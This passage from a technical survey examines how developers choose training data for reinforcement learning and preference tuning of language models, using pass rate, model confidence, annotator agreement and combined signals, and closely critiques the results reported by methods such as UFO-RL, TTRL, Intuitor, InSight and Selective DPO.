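sequence probability = Π p_t(y_t),

mean log-probability = (1/T) · Σ log p_t(y_t),

token entropy = −(1/T) · Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) · log p_t(v),

self-certainty = −(1/(T·V)) · Σ_t Σ_v log(V · p_t(v)).

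Sequence probability penalises longer answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 100 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.6% and one of 200 tokens has 0.004%. The mean log-probability per token is the same for both.

When the model is confident, token entropy is low and self-certainty is high. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's distribution. The two measures usually agree on when the model is more confident, but they can disagree, as this example with a four-token vocabulary shows.

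| Probabilities of the four tokens | Token entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

In the last row, the model splits most of the probability about evenly between two tokens, and the entropy reflects that uncertainty. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the near-zero probabilities of the other two tokens make it higher than in any other row.

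### Selecting prompts the model is unsure about

A developer looking for informative prompts would choose the one with the 5–2–1 split, since the model evidently hasn't settled on an answer, while one who needs a reliable pseudo-label would prefer a prompt on which all 8 rollouts agree. But if the reward is a match with the majority answer, a unanimous group adds nothing to a GRPO update, so the prompts with the most reliable pseudo-labels are the least useful for training.

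*UFO-RL* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses model confidence to find informative prompts without measuring pass rates. In slides on the method, Zhao (2025) calls it self-defeating to find these prompts by repeated sampling, since repeated sampling is the bottleneck that selection is supposed to remove.

For each prompt, UFO-RL takes one answer and computes s, the exponential of its mean log-probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It then scores the prompt as

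1 − (s − μ)²,

where μ is the average of s over the dataset, and keeps the top 10%. If μ is 0.8, a prompt with s = 0.75 scores 0.9975 and one with s = 0.5 scores 0.91. The target is the dataset's average confidence, so the difficulty of the selected prompts depends on the dataset. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 49% of the training problems in all 16 attempts, and "average" there may well mean easy.

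Confidence matched the pass rate fairly well, with a reported similarity of 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.80 to 0.86 for the largest ones. Scoring GSM8K by confidence with Qwen2.5-7B took 175 seconds, compared with 6,827 seconds for 16 samples per problem. That is 39 times faster, and the speed-up for the 0.5B model was 185 times. Generating one answer instead of 16 should be only about 16 times faster, so the timed procedure probably skipped generation. The paper's abstract also suggests this, but in its method section the model generates an answer first.

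The table gives accuracy in percent after training on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K: all data | Random 10% | UFO-RL 10% | MATH-500: all data | Random 10% | UFO-RL 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 52.7 | 42.0 | 46.3 | 30.8 | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 | 53.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.3 | 82.3 | 84.4 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
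| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 51.0 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 11.6 | 13.1 | 14.2 |

Training on the tenth of the data that UFO-RL selected beat training on a random tenth every time, by 1.0 to 4.3 points on GSM8K and 0.8 to 1.9 on MATH-500. The paper emphasises that UFO-RL often beat training on the full dataset and was 11 to 16 times faster. But any tenth of the data would bring most of that speed-up, and on MATH-500 the random tenth also beat the full dataset for four of the six models.

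One result suggests that confidence measures something besides difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.4% on GSM8K when the team trained it on the 10% of problems with the highest pass rates, but only 71.1% when they used the 10% with the highest confidence. They take this as a sign that confidence makes finer distinctions among easy problems. But if the high-confidence problems were merely easy, training on them should have done about as little harm as training on those with the highest pass rates. The most confident answers may have shared some other property, such as a repetitive style.

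### Rewarding answers the model is sure about

Most methods that use confidence to judge reliability turn it into a reward. The best known is test-time reinforcement learning, from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For each question, the policy generates 64 rollouts, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then trains on 32 of the rollouts, with a reward of 1 for those that match the pseudo-label and 0 for the rest. In the 5–2–1 example, each majority rollout would get an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29.

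The models were trained on each benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8 points on average across four benchmarks.

A model trained with TTRL on its own majority votes can become more accurate than the votes it started with. After training, a 1.5B model's single answers on AMC were on average more than 20 points more accurate than the starting model's majority vote. TTRL takes a new vote each time it returns to a question, so the pseudo-labels can improve along with the model.

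Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can work when most of the pseudo-labels chosen by voting are wrong. On AIME, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. If the pseudo-label is wrong and a rollout gives a different wrong answer, the rollout still correctly gets zero reward. The model's wrong answers varied so much that this happened most of the time. The 92% somewhat overstates the quality of the rewards, because when the pseudo-label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

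Some of TTRL's gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. After TTRL training on the easiest problems, it solved 71% of them, and its average answer length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Much of this gain may have come from learning to finish an answer properly.

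Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduce Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It drops the vote and uses each rollout's self-certainty as its reward in GRPO. They argue that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, so reasoning that makes a model more confident should often be better. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. The last two columns are coding tests.

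| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Reference answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The paper describes Intuitor as matching training with reference answers on mathematics, although Intuitor scored 2 to 3 points lower. Training with the vote came closer to the reference-answer results. Intuitor's advantage was in code, which it had not trained on.

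*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, which rewards the model for confidence, measured as negative token entropy. Confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens of a response, where the model states its answer. RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over five benchmarks from 50.2% to 57.7%, compared with 55.9% for TTRL's reward and 55.5% for Intuitor's. Its lead came entirely from AIME, without which TTRL was slightly ahead.

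Prabhudesai and colleagues also ran two controls. A reward for correctly formatting the answer, regardless of its content, raised the average to 52.8%, and so did a random reward. About a third of RENT's gain can therefore be achieved without any information about the answers.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports improvements from lowering entropy on a single unlabelled example for 10 steps. It describes the technique as reshaping the model's output distribution rather than as a learning method. If one question is enough, the choice of questions can't matter much for this kind of training.

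Co-rewarding was a response to evidence that such training can collapse. Besides the version with rephrased questions, it has one that takes the vote over answers from a slowly updated copy of the policy, so that the policy can't immediately change its own pseudo-labels. With Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH problems, the rephrasing version scored 93.7% on GSM8K, compared with 89.8% for a plain vote and 87.3% for reference answers. But training with reference answers gave better results on all three harder mathematics benchmarks, and both versions scored slightly below the plain vote on AIME. Before this training, the model scored only 28% on GSM8K but 72% on the much harder MATH-500, so formatting probably affected the GSM8K comparison too.

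Newer methods use agreement to decide how much to trust each pseudo-label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats the majority answer as correct only under strict consensus criteria, because a weak majority can amplify noise. It also adds negative labels to rule out other answers. Wang and colleagues' method makes more cautious updates on prompts with a low majority share, and it matched or beat the strongest comparable method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Neither approach helps when a large majority of the model's answers to a prompt are the same wrong answer.

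### Agreement among human annotators

Developers of preference data also select examples by agreement between people. They ask several annotators to judge the same answers and drop the cases where the judgments differ too much.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) filters samples by annotator agreement. At least three annotators rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. If their ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators joined, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. If those three still differed by more than 2 points, the team dropped the sample, which removed about 10% of the data. All the filters together left about half of the individual annotations unused. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.47 to 0.79 over the whole process, which also included clearer guidelines.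 *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar filter and reports a kappa of 0.89. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because its annotators reached no consensus.

The filter inflates these kappas. If five annotators rate an answer 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, the rule keeps only the three 4s, so the recorded ratings agree perfectly even though two of the five annotators found the answer unhelpful.

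The case for filtering assumes that each comparison has one right label. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated comparisons from a known reward function, then made the labels nearly random for a growing share of them. The reward models got worse, and the paper concludes that developers may need to filter out ambiguous samples. The simulation had only one true reward function, so it can't show what happens when people want different things.

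In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the samples that HelpSteer2's filter had dropped. Annotators preferred different answers, with more than a slight preference on at least one side, in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Three of the researchers classified the causes of disagreement in 50 such pairs from each dataset. The table lists the main causes, and a pair could have more than one.

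| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| One style of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row is mainly about mistakes, such as a false statement that one annotator noticed and another missed. Most of the other rows describe differences that a careful annotator would repeat. Filtering by agreement removes both kinds, because a 3–2 split looks the same whether the two people in the minority were careless or prefer short answers.

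Keeping the disputed pairs doesn't solve the problem if the developer replaces the votes with the majority's choice. A 3–2 split implies a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 under the Bradley-Terry model, but a majority label trains the reward model as though the vote were unanimous. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every individual vote. Their alternative, which predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, identified disputed pairs better.

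*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how choosing one answer can discard another acceptable one, even when people don't disagree. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent might accept either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. In 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing only one would discard an answer that most people accepted. However, this figure is weak evidence of shared cultural views. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern.

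Developers can separate some mistakes from real differences of opinion by collecting more judgments. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because a lone dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. If slips happen 1% of the time, two particular annotators both slip only 0.01% of the time, so two dissenters probably mean it. Asking the same person twice also helps, because differences of opinion between people can't explain why one person's ratings change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in one dataset where an annotator gave the same answer to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart on different occasions.

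Agreement can also be used to weight pairs instead of filtering them. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement to measure preference strength, and on one benchmark it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with about 30% fewer pairs.

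## Combining several signals

Pass rate, agreement and confidence each leave out something a developer needs to know. A 50% pass rate doesn't show whether the model is starting to solve a prompt or starting to forget it, or whether the estimate comes from 8 rollouts or 80. A developer also can't tell from any of these signals whether the reference answer is correct. Researchers who argue that no single score is enough usually cite cases like these, where two samples have the same score but should be treated differently.

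*Smart Picks in the Dark* makes a related argument about prompts without reference answers. It holds that the model can learn the most from prompts it usually gets wrong, but that its majority vote is also least reliable on those prompts. A developer therefore can't use a single cut-off to decide both whether to train on a prompt and whether to pay for its label.

Developers combine signals by multiplying them, by applying them as successive filters, or by using them to send samples to different kinds of training.

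### Multiplying scores

Multiplying signals favours samples that do reasonably well on all of them, because one factor near zero brings the whole product close to zero. TrajVal's score is such a product, while alignment potential subtracts one gap from another.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Training via Weighted Mutual Information Data Selection*, multiply a prompt's difficulty by how uncertain its pass rate still is. Their method, InSight, keeps running counts of successes and failures, α and β, as MoPPS does. Let n = α + β, and let m = α/n be the estimated pass rate. One more rollout should then reduce the variance of the estimate by

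m(1 − m) / (n + 1)².

The numerator is the familiar reward variance, but the denominator grows with every rollout, so a prompt can stay at 50% while further rollouts reveal less and less about it. InSight's score is

m(1 − m) · exp(−3(m − 0.3)²) · I,

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which the next 8 rollouts should reduce the entropy of the pass-rate distribution. The exponential favours harder prompts and moves the peak of the first two factors from 50% to about 42%.

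I is 0.77 for a prompt with counts of 1 and 1, and 0.18 for one with counts of 9 and 9, so InSight scores the first about four times as high. MaPP ranks the second higher because it is more likely to give a mixed group. The information InSight measures is about the pass rate, so it helps the selector, not the policy. Zhou and colleagues argue that better estimates improve later choices, which is plausible, but this benefit to the policy is indirect.

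The table gives average accuracy in percent on Countdown and five mathematics benchmarks. "Evidence only" picks the prompts with the fewest past rollouts.

| Model | Random | Evidence only | MoPPS | InSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.2 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.9 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |

Selecting prompts by evidence alone did no better than random selection. On the 7B model, selecting them by mean estimated pass rate, without MoPPS's random draws, gave 64.6%. The remaining parts of InSight therefore added 0.3 points.

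The training settings also cast doubt on the mathematics results. Training drew 25,600 prompts (100 steps of 256) from about 40,300 problems. With the usual starting counts of 1 and 1, an untried prompt scores more than twice as high as any prompt the model has tried. Each random pool of 4,096 candidates would contain well over 256 untried prompts, all with the same score. The rule as published would then amount to random sampling without repeats, and the mathematics gains over random selection may be noise. The counts could matter on Countdown, which had only 2,000 training problems. There, InSight beat random selection by 2.7 to 5.1 points but beat MoPPS by less than half a point.

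Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning-Zone Energy*, combine three measurements of the pass rate taken at different times. If p₀ is the pass rate before training, p the current one and μ a moving average of recent ones, the score is

(1 − p₀) · 4p(1 − p) · (1 + 0.3(p − μ)).

The factors represent initial difficulty, uncertainty about the outcome, and momentum. Suppose two prompts both have a 50% success rate. The first started at 12.5% and has risen from a recent average of 30%, so it scores 0.875 × 1 × 1.06 = 0.93. The second started at 75% and has fallen from a recent average of 70%, so it scores 0.25 × 1 × 0.94 = 0.24.

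Multiplying the signals also has a weakness. If all of a prompt's first 8 rollouts pass, its score is zero for the rest of training, even if the model later loses the ability to solve it. A prompt with a true pass rate of 80% has a 17% chance of passing all 8.

Cui and colleagues trained on the top 40% of prompts at each step. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three mathematics test sets, using each run's best checkpoint.

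| Model | All prompts | Random 40% | Learning-Zone Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.6 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 45.9% on AIME 2025 is a relative increase, from 12.2% to 17.8%. The method still generates rollouts for nearly every prompt, so most of its savings come from smaller updates.

The method also selects less sharply than its formula suggests, because before ranking it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.28 to a score that never exceeds 1.2. In each draw, a prompt with a score of 1 is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0. If the noise is as large as the paper describes, the gains therefore come from a mild preference for higher-scoring prompts.

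### Filters in sequence

Multiplying signals together lets a high value on one make up for a low value on another. A sample with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 (product 0.27) ranks above one with 0.5 and 0.5 (product 0.25). If a developer instead requires at least 0.4 on each signal, only the second sample passes.

Yang and colleagues use this approach in DE-Venus for pools that already have reference answers. The selector keeps prompts within a range of pass rates and, if too many remain, ranks them by the model's uncertainty. Filtering can also save compute if the test that needs less of it comes first. If a confidence filter uses one rollout on each of 10,000 prompts and removes half of them, and each remaining prompt then gets 8 rollouts, the total is 50,000 rollouts instead of the 80,000 needed without the filter. But the second test can't recover prompts that the first wrongly removes.

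### Different treatment for different samples

DE-Venus sorts prompts into three groups when the pool has no reference answers. Its main method for this is PivotTrace, from *Smart Picks in the Dark*.

1. **Score the pool.** The model answers each question once. PivotTrace counts "pivots", which are tokens that draw unusually strong attention from tokens 20 to 100 places later. They often mark points where the model abandons one line of reasoning for another, so a high count suggests uncertainty.
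2. **Label a few probes.** PivotTrace ranks the prompts by pivot count, takes 100 spread evenly across the ranking and obtains reference answers for them. The model then answers each probe several times to give a pass rate.
3. **Set the thresholds.** A window of 20 probes slides from the most certain end of the ranking to the least certain. The lower threshold is the average pivot count in the first window with a pass rate below 70%, and the upper threshold is the average in the first window below 30%.
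4. **Sort the prompts.** PivotTrace excludes prompts below the lower threshold, gives those between the thresholds a majority-vote pseudo-label, and sends those above the upper threshold to annotators.

On a pool of about 14,000 mathematics problems, this method excluded 42.1%, gave pseudo-labels to 28.6% and sent 29.3% for annotation. Qwen3-4B-Base then averaged 49.5% on mathematics and 64.9% on general reasoning, compared with 49.2% and 64.3% when trained on the full pool with all labels. Random selection with the same group sizes gave 46.4% and 61.2%. The share of labels was closer to a third when counting the probes and the 512 labelled problems used to prepare the base model.

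Each part of the sorting seems to help. Training only on the annotated prompts gave 47.6% in mathematics, adding all the others with pseudo-labels gave 48.9%, and excluding the easy ones gave 49.5%. The choice of which prompts to annotate also mattered. When the model trained on the full pool, annotating 8,272 randomly chosen prompts gave 47.7%, while annotating the 4,136 chosen by PivotTrace gave 48.9%.

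Most of this procedure doesn't depend on attention patterns, and DE-Venus can rank by entropy, self-certainty or agreement instead. Counting words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the model's answers gave 47.6% in mathematics, the same as entropy and 1.9 points below PivotTrace.

### Results with a tenth of the labels

DE-Venus's best-known result, obtained with 10% of the labels, comes from a different method, *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which checks majority-vote pseudo-labels against the model's internal activations. GeoMin first trains the model on the labelled prompts and records the activations at the end of each rollout. As training proceeds, the activations for correct and incorrect rollouts come to point in different directions. For an unlabelled prompt, GeoMin accepts the majority answer if the activations for the rollouts that gave it resemble those for correct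 rollouts and the activations for the other rollouts resemble those for incorrect ones.

Qwen3-8B-Base trained with GeoMin reached 47.9% on mathematics and 69.5% on general reasoning. It reached 46.7% and 69.0% with ordinary GRPO and every label, and 42.7% and 67.0% with TTRL, which uses no labels. Part of GeoMin's lead over full supervision may be unrelated to labels, because GeoMin also triples the advantages on labelled prompts where correct and incorrect rollouts are hard to tell apart.

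Yang and colleagues also tested DE-Venus in three business settings, reporting only relative scores. None of them used the full three-way sorting.

- **Loan credit.** The model predicted credit limits from 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. With the labelled examples alone set at 100, adding the unlabelled ones through TTRL or an entropy reward lowered the score to 97. GeoMin raised it to 114. TraPO, which trusts pseudo-labels whose pass rates develop like those of labelled prompts, raised it to 111.
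- **Medical empathy.** The developers dropped the 28% of examples on which the reward had not risen between two passes through the data. The score was 102.7, compared with 104.6 for all the data and 100 for the untrained model, so the filter gave up about two-fifths of the gain.
- **Safety training.** In one task, the developers kept 31% of the mathematics and instruction examples. Five of the six scores stayed within 0.5% of training on everything, and the sixth rose by 4.4%. In the other, keeping 13% of the instruction-following data left one score almost unchanged and raised three by 3.4% to 6.7%. Training converged in 63% to 75% fewer steps.

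The empathy and safety tests have no random subset of the same size for comparison, so they don't show how much of the result came from the selection. The loan test is more informative because all four methods had the same unlabelled examples.

### Four invented prompts

The following example is invented. The model answers each of four prompts 8 times.

| Prompt | Pass rate | Agreement | Reference answer | Verifier |
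|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | Right | Sound |
| B | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Right | Sound |
| C | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Wrong | Sound |
| D | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | Right | Accepts a wrong answer |

On prompt C, six rollouts give the right answer and two match the mistake in the answer key. Prompt D asks for two numbers, but the verifier compares only the first. Five rollouts get the first number right and give the same wrong second number.

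| Rule | Prompts kept |
|---|---|
| Pass rate from 20% to 80% | A, C, D |
| Agreement of at least 60% | B, C, D |
| Highest two by 4p(1 − p) × agreement | C (0.56), D (0.59) |
| Pass-rate filter, then agreement filter | C, D |
| Sorting by agreement | Annotate A, exclude B, pseudo-label C and D |

Prompt A is the only one that is both sound and informative, yet the product and the successive filters drop it and keep the two faulty prompts. Sorting does better because it sends A to be labeled and makes C usable by replacing the faulty answer key with a pseudo-label from the model's majority answer, which is correct.

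Every rule keeps D because its pass rate is moderate and its agreement is fairly high. Its pseudo-label is the shared mistake. Getting another reference answer wouldn't help, since the existing one is right. Only an audit of the verifier would expose the problem. Half of the prompts here are faulty, which exaggerates the danger for an ordinary dataset, but combining the signals doesn't reduce the danger from prompts like D.

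### More settings and shared errors

Each added signal brings settings that a developer has to choose. PivotTrace has about a dozen, although several hardly matter. Varying the number of probes between 50 and 200 moved its two thresholds, roughly 45 and 88 pivots, by no more than 3 pivots each. The attention window matters much more. With limits of 20 and 100 tokens, majority votes were 7.6 times as accurate on the prompts left unlabelled as on those sent for annotation, compared with 2.6 times without the limits.

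In Learning-Zone Energy, removing the uncertainty term reduced performance the most. Momentum improved the 1.5B model by 2.3 points at a weight of 0.3, but a weight of 0.15 gave a worse result than no momentum at all. A useful signal wouldn't normally help at one weight and hurt at half that weight, and the two benchmarks in this comparison have only 40 and 30 problems. InSight's advantage also depended on its settings. With half as many candidates per step, it tied with MoPPS on AIME for both models tested. Both papers compared settings on benchmarks also used for their main results, which tends to inflate the reported gains.

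The signals may also repeat one another. InSight and Learning-Zone Energy calculate every factor from the same verifier's decisions, so a wrong reference answer distorts all of them. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that self-certainty, token entropy and mean log-probability are partly equivalent as training rewards, because all three push the policy toward less varied output. But they aren't interchangeable for choosing data. In *Smart Picks in the Dark*, ranking prompts by entropy for a Llama model led to 31.1% accuracy in mathematics, and ranking them by self-certainty led to 23.7%.

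A second signal helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of wrong pseudo-labels. If their misses are independent, 4% of wrong pseudo-labels pass both checks. That rises to 12% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if they always coincide, in which case the second check adds nothing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rollouts from one policy can share errors, which makes a low correlation unlikely for signals computed from those rollouts alone. GeoMin and TraPO also use the model's own rollouts, but they use labelled examples to determine what a reliable rollout or pseudo-label looks like. In the loan test, they were the only methods that benefited from the unlabelled data.

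## Whether easy or hard examples teach more

InSight and Learning-Zone Energy both give extra weight to harder prompts. Many developers of preference data instead keep the pairs whose responses are easiest to tell apart. Researchers report large gains from both approaches.

### The case for easy pairs

In an early study, *Mixed Preference Optimization*, Gou and Nguyen (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on the 20,000 pairs whose two answers differed most in reward model score. The trained model's answers averaged a reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 after training on all 80,000 pairs. With PPO, which needs only prompts, the full set worked best.

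Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by how late in training a model learns to tell the two answers in a pair apart. Across 40 runs with different models, seeds and training data, the models learned held-out pairs in much the same order. Tracking this order requires an evaluation after every update, so to save compute, Gao and colleagues instead train a model with DPO on half of the dataset and compute its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. This validation loss is 0.13 for an implicit gap of 2, 0.69 for a gap of 0 and 2.13 for a gap of −2. The hardest pairs are therefore those with the smallest or most negative gaps, which Qi and colleagues recommend keeping.

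Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, averages this loss over three random splits and trains on the easiest half of the pairs. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
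| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The DPO scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gain. But Gao and colleagues also ran their own comparison, tuning the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reusing it for the easy subset. The easy subset did better for all four models on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

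Leaving out the hard pairs can improve a model's chat scores while making it worse at another task. Mistral's accuracy on the GSM8K math benchmark was 30.4% after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised it to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of mathematical examples, which tend to be hard, and to a conversational style that broke the required answer format.

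Lin et al., in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a statistical argument for easy pairs. They show that when reward gaps are large and consistent, the loss on a finite dataset estimates the expected loss more accurately.

The broadest evidence comes from *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026), by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues. To separate difficulty from other factors, they treated a reward model's scores as the truth. Easier pairs, those with a wider gap between the two responses' scores, gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, particularly with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy.

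### The case for hard prompts

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which prompts a developer should label when the budget covers only a tenth of them. They measured each prompt's pass rate before training, using 5 rollouts for GSM8K and 10 for Shuffled Objects, a task about tracking items as people swap them. They trained models with GRPO on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a tenth near the median or a random tenth, always for the same number of updates. The table gives the gain in accuracy in points and, in the last two columns, the share of updates with a mixed group.

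| Task and model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Random | Mixed, easy | Mixed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 | 4% | 34% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 8% | 30% |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 | 7% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 21% | 55% |
| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 | 9% | 14% |
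| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 | 2% | 14% |
| Shuffled Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 14% | 19% |

Training on the hardest tenth of the examples worked best every time. Pikus and colleagues say it often beat the easiest tenth by more than 30 points, but it did so in two of the seven comparisons. It beat a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points on GSM8K. The gap over random selection was larger on Shuffled Objects, but a tenth of that training set is only 12 problems.

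The GSM8K gains are large enough to be a little suspicious. A gain of 39 points means that Qwen3-14B started below 61% on grade-school problems, while the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 67% before training in the Intuitor experiments. Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers or put them in the expected format, and some of the "hard" problems may only have been those the model left unfinished or formatted wrongly.

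Pikus and colleagues also report that only the model trained on hard prompts improved on AIME 2025. Its score rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, a difference of one question on the 15-question test.

### Two meanings of "hard"

In work on preference data, a hard example is usually a pair with a small reward gap, while in RLVR it is a prompt with a low pass rate. These are different properties, because a small gap can come from a prompt that is very hard or very easy. With rewards of 0 or 1, if a model solves a prompt with probability p, two random rollouts get different rewards with probability 2p(1 − p), which is also the average gap between them. That average is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% but only 0.095 at both 5% and 95%.

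A hard prompt can also supply an easy pair. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 rollouts have a 96% chance of including at least one right answer. Pairing that answer with a wrong one gives the widest reward gap the verifier allows.

This helps reconcile the two GRPO results. Wibisono and colleagues define difficulty by the reward gap, and GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. A prompt whose answers differ widely in reward should therefore be useful for GRPO, even if the model rarely solves it. Their result also rules out the explanation that DPO needs easy examples while GRPO needs hard ones.

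"Hard" is ambiguous even within preference learning. When Gao and colleagues divided pairs into three levels by validation loss, the explicit gaps overlapped heavily across levels, whether the scores came from ArmoRM or GPT-4. Dropping pairs with a high validation loss is therefore quite different from dropping pairs with a small explicit gap, although both are described as removing hard examples. This ambiguity doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues disagree with Qi and colleagues, since both use the implicit gap.

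### Label errors

Pairs with small gaps often have wrong labels. Gou and Nguyen found that their reward model was much less accurate on pairs with a gap below 1, which made up more than half of one dataset. Gao and colleagues judged that two of their three highest-loss examples were mislabelled. Dropping hard pairs also helped more on UltraFeedback, which has known label errors, than on a cleaner dataset.

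Gao and colleagues nevertheless argue that labeling errors are not the main problem, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. This is a weak test, since reversing the labels would make them more accurate only if most of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong.

They also tried reversing only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's rankings. This raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, compared with 12.0 and 6.7 for Selective DPO. This is better evidence against the label-error explanation, although the test misses any wrong labels that match ArmoRM's rankings.

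Easy pairs still did better in Wibisono and colleagues' test with an oracle, where no label is wrong if the labels follow the oracle's scores. Label errors may increase the advantage of easy pairs, but they don't seem to be necessary for it.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback's answer pairs into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell as the gap shrank. They explain that this can happen even when the labels are correct, because the updates that raise one answer's probability and lower the other's partly cancel when the two are nearly alike. DPO can then make both answers less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

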